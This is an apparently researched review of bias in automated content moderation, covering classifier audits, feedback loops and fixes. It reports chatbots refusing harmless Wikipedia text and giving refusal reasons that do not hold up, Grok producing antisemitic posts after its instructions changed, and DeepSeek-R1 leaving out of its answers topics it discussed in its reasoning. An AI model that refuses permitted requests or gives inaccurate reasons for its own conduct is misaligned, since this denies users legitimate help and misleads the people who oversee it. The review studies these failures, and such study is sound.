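An early controlled test varied a model's pretraining text while keeping its abuse labels the same. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from Reddit or the news. They first removed text that a hate-speech classifier had flagged, so that the collections would differ in politics but contain little open abuse.

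A questionnaire of 62 political statements then placed each model on scales from −10 to 10. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most other shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64.

The researchers next fine-tuned RoBERTa and four of its partisan copies to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples and settings for each. The models performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in how they classified hate speech against particular groups.

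The political text caused those differences, not the abuse labels, which were the same for every model. Someone who audited only the finished models might have blamed the labels, so the audits of commercial systems below call for caution. Reddit's moderators influence which posts remain available for training, but Feng and colleagues didn't test the effect of the moderators' removals.

Later experiments varied who supplied the labels. For *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), researchers asked raters which comments on American news about LGBTQ+ people were "hope speech", roughly meaning supportive. They then fine-tuned separate models on labels from Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models agreed with one another more than the raters had, but the raters' politics still affected the models' verdicts. For example, some verdicts from the model trained on Republicans' labels reflected those raters'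 opposition to including trans people.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) looked for similar effects in the text models write. Models fine-tuned on women's feedback wrote less toxic answers than those fine-tuned on men's, with an average difference of 0.035. Models wrote more emotionally aware answers when fine-tuned on feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and from white raters than from Black raters. The effects were specific; women's feedback about toxicity, for instance, had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

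These experiments are good evidence that a model can pick up the views of the people who label its training data. None of them used platform moderators' decisions, though, and the effect on a commercial chatbot could be much weaker.

### Seven systems, the same hate speech

Commercial systems give very different scores to the same hateful sentence. For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining the word "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to action. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so a difference in scores between groups couldn't come from one group being the subject of nastier real posts. The researchers gave the sentences to seven systems. The table shows average scores from six of them for two groups, on a scale where 1 is the most hateful.

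| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The disagreement was widespread. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' scores was above 0.2.

The systems' verdicts may differ less than their scores do. OpenAI's service seems to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so the average sentence about "woke people" scores above the threshold on both. Perspective measures toxicity rather than hate speech, which makes its scores harder to compare with the others.

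OpenAI's low score for "woke people" and high score for Christians may also reflect its policy. Its definition of hate, which Chance and Chang quote, covers religion but not political opinions. A service that applied this definition perfectly would treat the two groups differently, even if it had learned from unbiased labels.

The audit's harmless sentences can be hard to judge. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes treat such high scores as false positives, but some platforms ban praise of hate groups. The systems also disagreed about sentences that called a group "great people" but used an anti-Black slur to name it. Claude scored these at 0.86 or higher, and OpenAI's service scored them at 0.14 or lower. Whether such a sentence is hateful depends partly on who wrote it, but the audit's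 sentences are artificial and have no author.

The researchers suggest the differences come from a mix of training data, model design and thresholds. Their test can't separate these factors, so it doesn't show whether abuse labels cause the differences.

### Acceptable text that gets flagged

Proebsting and colleagues measured mistakes on acceptable text only. For each identity group, they calculated

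speech suppression = false-positive rate for text about the group ÷ overall false-positive rate

A value of 2 means that a system wrongly flags text about the group twice as often as text in general. For systems that return only scores, the researchers compared typical scores instead. They tested five services, including Claude with a moderation prompt, on social media posts and comments and on text closer to what chatbots write, such as plot summaries. They counted a summary as acceptable if the film or show was rated suitable for teenagers.

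Every service had a value well above 1 for at least one group. The highest was 5.05, for OpenAI's service on chatbot-style text about men. Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of such text, compared with 8% of acceptable chatbot-style text overall. Perspective did best, with a highest value of 1.58, for posts and comments about LGBT people. Jigsaw's long effort to reduce such errors may explain this.

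The figures for men probably reflect film plots more than prejudice. The researchers read 50 of Claude's mistakes on chatbot-style text, and 32 involved violence, which may be more common in films about men. In the test where only the identity word changed, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged no sentences about men.

The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. Services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about religions other than Christianity as hate. One would expect this if the services had learned from data in which each pair of subjects often appeared together. That data could have been text labeled for abuse or ordinary web text, from which a model can learn the same associations without labels.

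Chance and Chang studied reclaimed slurs using 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. They compared these judgements with verdicts from four guard models or moderation services, four general-purpose models and Perspective. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the n-word, almost every system did worse than chance.

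About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every reclaimed use.

The comparison put the software at some disadvantage. The people judging the posts were told to suppose that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt for the models didn't mention this. Also, WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The audit is still good evidence that these systems are unsuitable for judging reclaimed slurs on a platform, where they would rarely have information about who the author is. Chance and Chang acknowledge that their results can't establish why the systems did worst on the n-word.

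Rebecca Dorn and Lee Kezar of the University of Southern California found similar problems with slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. They collected non-derogatory uses, had gender-queer people annotate them, and tested five language models. Cohen (2024) reports in *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news item from the university, that the models were right less than 24% of the time in some cases. The figure is probably a score that combines precision and recall, not a simple error rate. In a separate study, Dorn found that tweets from less represented gender groups received higher toxicity scores. A shortage of harmless examples could explain this, as it did for the word "gay" in Jigsaw's early classifier, but Cohen doesn't mention anyone testing this by retraining a model with more of them.

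Slurs and swear words explain only some of the cases where models wrongly flag acceptable comments. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on comments that people had judged acceptable. GPT-4o was less likely to flag comments without offensive terms, but these were so common that they made up about half of its false positives. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo called "Yes you are." toxic. In a wider comparison, all eleven models were more likely to flag acceptable comments that contained offensive terms, and larger models generally made fewer mistakes than smaller ones from the same group.

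Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to imagine who had written each inoffensive comment and why, to find out what the models associated with it. The models brought up politics, debate and conspiracy theories more often for comments they had wrongly flagged than for those they had correctly accepted. Putting a topic cue before a comment also changed how often the models flagged it. The topic therefore affects the verdict, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models learned this from abuse labels or from training on a lot of angry political arguments.

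### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Dai and colleagues used Wikipedia to measure over-refusal, because its articles are rarely abusive. They asked chatbots to repeat 3,121 articles related to 421 social issues and ran the test again every two weeks. They gave the same articles directly to OpenAI's moderation service. Between July and September 2025, the refusal or flagging rates were:

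| System | Articles refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

GPT-5 appears to refuse far less than GPT-4.1, but most of the difference may have nothing to do with sensitive subjects. GPT-4.1 blamed the length of the article for 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 for only 5.2%. Without those refusals, the rates are roughly

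GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%

GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

The stated reasons for refusing aren't reliable, however. GPT-4.1 gave length as one reason for refusing to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated a longer article on more than 380 occasions. The refusal rates also leave out replies that neither repeated the text nor openly refused.

OpenAI's moderation service applied its violence label to 81.5% of the articles it flagged, including a biography mentioning the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A service that treats describing violence as promoting it makes much the same mistake as a classifier that flags people for quoting an insult.

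Refusals sometimes increased suddenly. In about two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing to repeat two articles about abortion that it had repeated before. The researchers note that both subjects were in the news but found no OpenAI announcement that would explain the changes. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are out of date.

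Lipphardt and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,118 sensitive prompts, 13 languages, 15 models and connections from 12 countries. They collected more than 700,000 replies and counted outright refusals and "soft moderation", such as evasive answers. Together these made up 33.8% of replies in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. Prompts about hate speech and generally dangerous subjects led to more moderation than those about politics or religion. The models also differed greatly. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused or evaded 54.4% of the prompts about sexuality written for Germany, while GPT-4.1 refused or evaded 6.9%.

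These rates don't measure over-refusal, because the researchers chose prompts that they expected models to moderate, and some were openly hateful. When a model answered "Gay people are a burden to our society" by disagreeing and calling for respect, they counted the reply as soft moderation. Their classifier also found soft moderation more than three times as often as Gemini and ChatGPT did.

The difference between languages is more informative than the totals, but its cause is uncertain. Lipphardt and colleagues speculate that models were trained on too little Zulu to assess it well and therefore answer cautiously. They also suggest that software may split harmless Zulu words into pieces that resemble forbidden ones. They did not test either explanation, and neither requires biased moderation labels.

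### Skews that began elsewhere

A company's own account sometimes suggests that something other than abuse labels caused a chatbot's offensive output. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. In its apology, xAI blamed a change to the code around the chatbot that had been active for about 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. The change added instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, so Grok repeated extremist views from X's users.

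If this account is right, xAI could stop the behaviour by removing the instructions, without retraining the model. Removing instructions would not fix a skew that came from training labels. But the account comes from the company responsible, and it doesn't explain where the model learned to write such things.

Chinese law is a likely reason for DeepSeek's omissions about Chinese politics. Dai and colleagues note that Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". In their test, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the articles on subjects sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

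Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the two. On 12 topics it returned an error or nothing. On another 72, it discussed the topic in its reasoning but used none of the topic's keywords in its answer. Neither happened with 20 less sensitive topics.

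When the model omits from its answer what it has just discussed in its reasoning, something in its later training or in the software around it must have suppressed the material. Censors' deletion of posts can't explain the omission, because the model has evidently learned about these subjects. Qiu and colleagues don't establish whether the training or the software is responsible.

DeepSeek's training and its online service may both contribute to its refusals. When Lipphardt and colleagues ran the model on their own server, it refused or evaded about 24% of the prompts about religion in China, compared with 41% for the company's online version. If the two versions are otherwise the same, the model learned some of the behaviour in training and the online service adds more. DeepSeek could have trained the model on labels from Chinese censors, but there is no public evidence that it did.

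### Do many platforms share the same errors?

Most platforms adapt an existing language model instead of building their own, so many could inherit the same errors from a shared model. Wisniak, writing for the civil society group ECNL, calls this risk "algorithmic monoculture."

Suppose someone publishes a harmless post on five platforms, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly removing it. If the platforms' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five remove the post is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same settings, it is 10%. The average number of wrongful removals is the same either way, but with a shared model the person is far more likely to be left with no platform on which to publish the post.

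The disagreement that Fasching and Lelkes found is strong evidence against the whole industry sharing one set of errors. Even systems from one company can differ, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did on articles about Israel. The disagreement is weaker evidence against Wisniak's claim, which is about platforms that use the same model. Two platforms that both buy OpenAI's moderation service may still make the same mistakes, even if that service disagrees with Mistral's.

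When a developer adapts a model, its errors seem to persist in some cases but not others. Chance and Chang compared guard models with the general-purpose models they were built on. Google's ShieldGemma was much better at recognising reclaimed slurs than Gemma 2, its base model, while Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 scored almost the same. The two Llama models may misjudge the same posts, but similar scores don't prove that they do.

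Different companies' systems do seem to share some weaknesses. Nearly all the systems in Chance and Chang's audit did worst on the n-word, and Proebsting and colleagues found that every service they tested was harsher on acceptable text about non-Christian religions. Switching suppliers might therefore change many of a platform's verdicts without helping the people most systems misjudge.

Wisniak's example, that a shared model could spread the over-removal of posts about Palestine, remains untested. A direct test would submit the same acceptable posts to several platforms that share a model and several that use different ones, then compare how often the platforms in each group removed the same posts. Outsiders would first need to know which model each platform uses.

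## When automated verdicts become the next labels

When software removes a post, its verdict enters the moderation record just as a reviewer's would. If an engineer later trains a new classifier on that record, the new classifier learns the old one's mistakes along with its correct decisions. It then repeats those mistakes, which enter the record again.

Researchers can create another kind of loop, without a platform, by using the same toxicity classifier to choose a language model's training text and to grade its output. If the classifier wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, the model is trained on less of that dialect and probably uses it less. The classifier then rates the model's output as less toxic, even though that output may be no less abusive.

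Researchers have documented parts of the grading loop in detail, but their findings aren't evidence for the moderation loop, which nobody outside the platforms has been able to follow from start to finish.

### How wrong removals stay in the record

Suppose a classifier removes 500 posts, of which 400 break the rules and 100 are harmless. Ten users appeal the removal of their harmless posts, and reviewers restore eight of the posts. The platform corrects those eight labels, leaving 492 posts labeled as violating, of which 92 (19%) are harmless.

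The platform's statistics would suggest an error rate of 1.6%, because reviewers overturned eight of 500 removals. The true rate is 20%, and most of the gap comes from the 90 authors who never appealed.

An engineer now trains two possible replacements for the old classifier and tests them against the recorded labels. One copies the old classifier exactly, and the other makes no mistakes.

| | Copy of the old classifier | Perfect classifier |
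|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 500 | 400 |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 0 |
| Share of "violating" labels matched | 100% | 81% |

On this test the perfect classifier seems to miss 92 violations, so the engineer would probably choose the copy.

People could find the error by checking a random sample of the removals. If they judged 100 of the 500 posts, they would expect about 20 to be harmless, and would usually find between 13 and 27. Even 13 in 100 is far more than the eight in 500 that appeals uncovered. To find abuse the classifier missed, they would need a second random sample, from the posts that stayed up. An ordinary review queue can't replace either sample, because its posts aren't typical.

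Copying keeps an error alive but doesn't by itself make it grow. Suppose a share h of each new set of "violating" labels comes from reviewers who are always right, and the rest from the current classifier. If each new classifier is wrong as often as its labels are, the share of wrong removals after n rounds is

w × (1 − h)ⁿ

where w is the share at the start. With w at 19% and half the labels from people, it falls to 0.6% after five rounds. With a tenth from people it is still 11%, and with none it stays at 19%. Real classifiers are less tidy than this. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out in training, while a consistent one, such as treating every quoted insult as an attack, could spread to posts that the old classifier had judged correctly.

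### Filtering and grading with the same classifier

Perspective could easily create the grading loop because researchers used it for so many purposes. In a 2026 paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that had used or studied the tool.

| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a classifier to compare with others | 83 |
| To grade language models or test them for abuse | 61 |
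| To measure toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

The survey puts each paper in only one category, so it doesn't show how many projects used Perspective for both filtering and grading. Welbl and colleagues did both, for example, but the survey counts their paper only under filtering. Sorting the papers also took some judgement. One researcher did it by hand, and a language model that read the same passages agreed on the type of use about 80% of the time.

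Hartmann and colleagues describe the loop in three steps. Researchers label text with Perspective and train models on the labels. They then test those models against Perspective's scores, or against a benchmark Perspective helped label. Finally, they use Perspective to grade language models built with the same labels. A model that has learned Perspective's mistakes can do well on such a test because the test contains the same mistakes.

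The loop can also hide abuse that the classifier misses. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. A developer who used it to filter whole web pages would have kept pages that became abusive only after that point, and a long answer from the finished model could have passed a Perspective test for the same reason.

Welbl and colleagues came closest to measuring the loop, because they also had people check Perspective's scores. They chose Perspective as their filter because it matched the automatic test most closely. In a different treatment, they blocked a finished model's toxic outputs with a separate classifier, so that Perspective wouldn't both block outputs and score them. But they trained that classifier on Civil Comments, whose labels also came from Jigsaw, so it may share some of Perspective's mistakes.

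At least three people rated each of 300 texts per model. Their ratings and Perspective's scores both showed that toxicity had fallen, but they differed on the texts Perspective still scored above 0.75. After the strongest treatments, most of these were false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5.

Here Perspective's mistakes made the model look worse than it was, which complicates the claim that errors in the loop look like success. But a developer who kept trying to lower the score could then achieve a false success by making the model mention gay people less often, even if its writing became no less abusive.

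Part of the disagreement probably comes from toxic writing becoming rarer. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw calibrated Perspective on a set of comments of which half were toxic, so a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance only in a set like that. If only 5% of a model's texts are toxic, and the scores otherwise behave in the same way, then

odds = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.12

chance = 0.12 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 11%

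The better a filter works, the less a high score from the same classifier means.

Welbl and colleagues also had the models continue tweets written in African American English and White-aligned English. Perspective's scores and the human ratings gave different impressions of the results.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective: at least one toxic continuation in 25, ordinary model | 72% | 59% |
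| Perspective: the same, strictest filter | 22% | 14% |
| People: average toxicity, ordinary model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| People: average toxicity, strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The two measures aren't the same, and people rated only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, which may be too few to detect a small difference. Still, a developer who saw only Perspective's results would conclude that the filtered model responds more abusively to African American English, and the human ratings don't support that conclusion.

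This is good evidence that a classifier can mislead developers about a model it helped to create. But Welbl and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on text filtered by an unrelated classifier, so their experiment can't separate the effect of using Perspective twice from Perspective's ordinary mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues don't measure that effect either. They wrote a position paper, and they acknowledge that their argument about the loop rests on "convergent qualitative evidence" and their search of the literature.

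Other classifiers could create the same loop. OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) says moderation classifiers are useful at every stage of building a language model, from work on large datasets to testing and release. The paper also warns that deciding labels by majority vote can mute the opinions of marginalised people. A developer who used a classifier trained on such labels at every stage would carry the majority's view into both the model and its test.

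### When the grader changes

The grading loop becomes harder to detect if the classifier changes between tests. RealToxicityPrompts is a useful case because it used Perspective's scores to choose about 100,000 sentences, with equal numbers from each quarter of the scale, and also uses Perspective to score how models continue them.

For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) did the rescoring that roughly halved the number of toxic prompts. They report a 49% fall, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,000.

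They also rescored existing outputs from 37 models on HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tasks. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking, though the least toxic models hardly moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic, because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

None of the models had generated new text. HELM had been running for only about six months, but it had kept each model's scores from when that model was added, so models added later had often been scored by a more lenient version of Perspective.

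Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. One recent method's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective. Someone who compared the new figure with an older method's published score could have credited the recent method with a drop that came from a change in Perspective.

Rescoring only the models' outputs can also mislead. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because fewer prompts scored as toxic under the newer version of the scoring tool, and those that still did were harsher and led to more toxic continuations.

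The rescoring is strong evidence that a toxicity grade depends on the classifier's version. It doesn't show which version was more accurate, or that the grading loop makes bias worse over time.

### Meta's move to AI review

The moderation loop depends on the share of verdicts that still come from people, which is falling at Meta. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would soon cut back on the contractors who supply many of its human moderators.

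The change then sped up. According to heise online's summary of the June Financial Times report, language models had already taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and Meta planned to raise this to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder gives the target as more than 90%. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers the same report, but its headline is misleading because the 90% refers to review tasks rather than employees.

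TikTok is also giving more of its moderation work to AI, and in 2025 it put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk.

Meta says its tests support the change. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, it said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. But employees who spoke to the Guardian in November said the systems often get nuance wrong, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Some of the remaining teams have half the staff they used to.

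Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers judge 9,000 posts in English and 1,000 in other languages, and get 10% of each group wrong, making 1,000 mistakes. If AI gets 8% of the English posts and 15% of the others wrong, it makes 870 mistakes (720 + 150). That is 13% fewer overall, but people writing in the other languages are 50% more likely to face a wrong verdict than before. Meta's statement doesn't break down error rates by language, so it can't settle the dispute.

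The employees' account has its own weaknesses. They are unnamed, they see the cases that go wrong more often than those that go right, and they may have reason to resent a change that is costing colleagues their jobs. But insiders who spoke to the Financial Times in June also complained that the models removed or hid harmless posts, so the criticism comes from more than one newspaper's interviews.

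Outside counts are consistent with this but hard to interpret. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about a sixfold increase in the monthly average. Some of the increase may have come from more people knowing about the group and sending it cases. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were wrong or how many AI caused.

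Appeals may also correct fewer errors than they used to. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users banned by mistake often have to appeal to more AI. A second model with more context might catch the error, but the same model with the same information will probably give the same verdict. If it did, all ten appeals in the earlier example would fail, and all 100 wrong labels would stay in the record. The platform would report no overturned removals, which could look like perfect accuracy.

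Automation can reduce human checks on missed abuse as well. According to TechRound's account of Meta's report for early 2025, language models remove posts from the review queue when they are confident that the posts are harmless. This saves reviewers' time, but if a model is confidently wrong about a kind of abuse, reviewers will rarely see it. An engineer who later uses those posts as examples of acceptable content will train the next model to miss the same kind of abuse.

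### Do AI verdicts train later models?

The clearest public sign of the moderation loop is Reddit's harassment filter, which was trained partly on content that the company's internal tools had removed. Reddit doesn't say whether people checked those removals first, so it's unclear how many unreviewed automated verdicts the filter was trained on.

The reports about Meta describe training on human decisions. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) points out that the company will lose this source as it gives up human moderation, while what people post keeps changing. Meta could keep using old decisions, but they would not cover new slang and might follow rules it has since changed, such as its rule on "shaheed". It could also pay a small group of experts to label new posts, or train on its AI's verdicts. There is no public evidence of how far Meta relies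 on each of these options.

In a summary of the training data for Muse Spark, the model that Meta told staff to use for moderation, Meta (2026) states that the images, video and audio came partly from its own products and services, and that outside vendors and Meta staff "curated and enriched" them. Enriching data could mean adding many kinds of labels. The description of these data doesn't mention moderation verdicts, so it is poor evidence of whether Meta used them.

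Language models have also helped build moderation classifiers outside social media companies. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 to speed up this work, including writing clearer definitions of the categories. People checked the quality and helped with difficult cases. This is a weaker form of the moderation loop, in which a model can influence a classifier through the definitions even if none of its verdicts become labels. In the report, OpenAI calls for more testing to make sure such classifiers don't make bias in moderation worse.

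No published experiment appears to have measured the moderation loop on a real platform. To measure it, a platform could start with one classifier and train two series of successors. In the first series, each classifier would learn from the previous one's removals after appeals. In the second, each would also learn from random posts that people had judged. After several rounds, the platform would compare the two series on a fresh random sample, separately for each language and dialect. If wrongful removals rose only in the first series, the loop would be the likely cause.

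The closest research simulates automated decisions in general rather than moderation specifically. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) classifies feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision affects, using content recommendation as an example. In one simulation, recommendations produced accurate new information about users' interests, from which the system gradually learned those interests. In another, each decision changed the probability of the outcome that the system later recorded, which biased the data on both simulated groups. A feedback loop can therefore correct errors if it returns accurate information. In moderation, that information would have to come from successful appeals or from people who check posts independently of the software.

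## Which corrections have reduced the bias

Adding harmless examples that mention the affected groups is the best-supported correction. Dixon and colleagues retrained a classifier on such examples, and its bias fell. Telling annotators which dialect they are reading changes their labels, but the researchers who tried it didn't train a classifier on the new labels. Giving a model a platform's written rules works about as well as showing it past decisions, but the researchers who compared them didn't test which was fairer.

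A correction can also replace one error with another. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive, so that it flags fewer harmless posts in a dialect, also leaves the dialect's speakers less protected from abuse. A fall in false positives is therefore an improvement only if missed abuse doesn't rise to match it.

### What annotators know

In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators were less likely to say that a tweet in African American English (AAE) could offend someone when a prompt gave the tweet's dialect or asked them to consider the author's likely race.

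The effect on annotators' own reactions was weaker. Without a prompt, they said 26.9% of the time that an AAE tweet offended them personally. This fell to 23.2% with the dialect prompt, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 18.0% with the race prompt. The dialect prompt seems mainly to have changed what people expected others to find offensive. That change could still help with a definition like Perspective's, which is based on whether a comment would drive other people away.

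The experiment doesn't show how many of the changed labels were corrections, because the published results combine abusive and harmless tweets. Some annotators may have stopped misreading friendly tweets while others began to excuse abusive ones. The prompts also relied on software that sometimes misidentifies the dialect.

Another option is to recruit annotators who already know the language. Sabadin and colleagues compared their five systems with native speakers at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. The system was reliably worse than an individual speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Native speakers evidently know things that these systems have not learned, but the study didn't train a system on the speakers' labels.

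Recruiting annotators by race is a poor substitute for testing whether they know the dialect, since Black and white annotators rated African American English similarly in the 2021 study by Sap and colleagues. Recruitment also burdens the people recruited. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, argued in a talk reproduced by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript* that demands for more cultural context in moderation amount to enlisting the targets of abuse to control it.

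Language models might spare human annotators some of this work by imitating them. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) describes models that rated posts while playing Black or conservative characters. The Black characters rated some reclaimed uses of the n-word as much less toxic than the conservative ones did, which matches a pattern among human annotators. But the overall shifts in ratings were small and not always conclusive, so role-playing models aren't yet a good replacement for asking people.

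### Keeping disagreement

Suppose ten people rate a harmless post in African American English (AAE). Six of the eight who don't know the dialect call the post toxic, but neither of the two who know the dialect does.

| What the dataset keeps | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| The majority's answer | Toxic |
| The share of annotators | 60% toxic |
| The share in each group | 75% toxic among those who don't know the dialect, 0% among those who do |

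The overall share shows that the post is contested, but only the last row suggests why. With that row, an engineer could give more weight to the people who understand the post, or send them similar posts.

Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to keep disagreements among annotators and base its score on how many people agree. They didn't test whether this makes a classifier fairer. Keeping only the overall share who agree would do little to reduce bias if nearly all the annotators misread a dialect in the same way.

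Some disagreements are about values or the meaning of a rule, and more careful labelling won't settle them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had two people examine posts that two language models had judged differently under Bluesky's rules. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other had labelled it safe, the two people preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. A dataset can record this disagreement, but a platform still has to decide whether to keep the post up.

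### Adding harmless examples

Sony PlayStation had much the same problem with its moderation data that Jigsaw had with the word "gay". Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports a talk by Ratnakar Pawar, a machine learning engineer at the company. Its classifiers had learned from previously moderated content, in which protected groups often appeared in discriminatory posts, so they tended to flag "celebratory identity speech", which mentions those groups positively.

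The company used a language model to write more training examples based on past moderation data. The new examples were more varied than that data and balanced harmful and harmless mentions of each group. Staff tracked the results separately for each group and checked the work at every stage. According to Bernard, the classifiers then produced fewer false positives affecting minority communities, without a corresponding rise in missed abuse.

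This case is unusually relevant because it traces a bias to a company's own moderation data rather than labels from paid raters. But it is an employee's account of the company's work, and Bernard gives no figures. Dixon and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to the size of the effect. Their added passages removed less than a third of the variation in false positives between identity words.

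A cheaper method inserts identity words into examples that already have labels. An engineer could change "I love my neighbours" to "I love my gay neighbours" and keep the label "harmless". *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) uses such insertions to make safety datasets more diverse. They don't always remove the bias. OpenAI's moderation service was trained partly on sentences of this kind and still over-flagged text about LGBT people.

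Adding examples also leaves the old labels unchanged. If annotators marked hundreds of friendly AAE tweets as offensive, adding sentences in standard English about Black people would not correct those labels.

### Reviewing posts that nobody reported

A review queue overrepresents people whose posts attract reports. To correct this, a platform can have people judge a random sample of posts, whether or not anyone reported them. The resulting data includes examples of ordinary acceptable posts and some abuse that users and software missed.

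Random review is slow because most posts are harmless. Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts broke the rules, so a reviewer would read about 37 posts to find one violation. They also checked 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled posts Bluesky had already labelled, and 34.6% of the unlabelled posts broke the rules. Reviewing similar posts finds abuse much faster, but it will rarely find abuse unlike anything the platform has caught before.

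A platform can combine reported and random posts if it records how likely it was to choose each one. Each post then counts in proportion to

weight = 1 ÷ chance of being chosen

If reviewers check one in ten reported posts and one in 10,000 unreported ones, each reported post they check should count as ten posts and each unreported one as 10,000. In the earlier example of two groups that broke the rules equally often but attracted different numbers of reports, accurate reviewers using these weights would find the same 2% rate in both. The estimate would be unstable because finding a single violation among the unreported posts could change it a great deal. The platform would also need a separate sample for a small community, because 1,000 random posts would include only about ten in a dialect that makes up 1% of posts.

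Random selection doesn't stop reviewers from misreading posts. Majumdar and colleagues judged each post without the surrounding conversation, so a reviewer who saw only the woman's reply about "parasites" could make the original mistake again. The researchers used their sample to test models, not to train them, so their results don't show how much less biased a classifier would be if it were trained on such a sample.

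### Written rules instead of past verdicts

Willner argues that a language model can apply a written policy instead of copying moderators' past decisions, including their mistakes. Within a week or two of first trying this at OpenAI, he and some colleagues had GPT-4 matching his decisions more than 90% of the time. Agreement with one expert doesn't show that the model was fair to every group.

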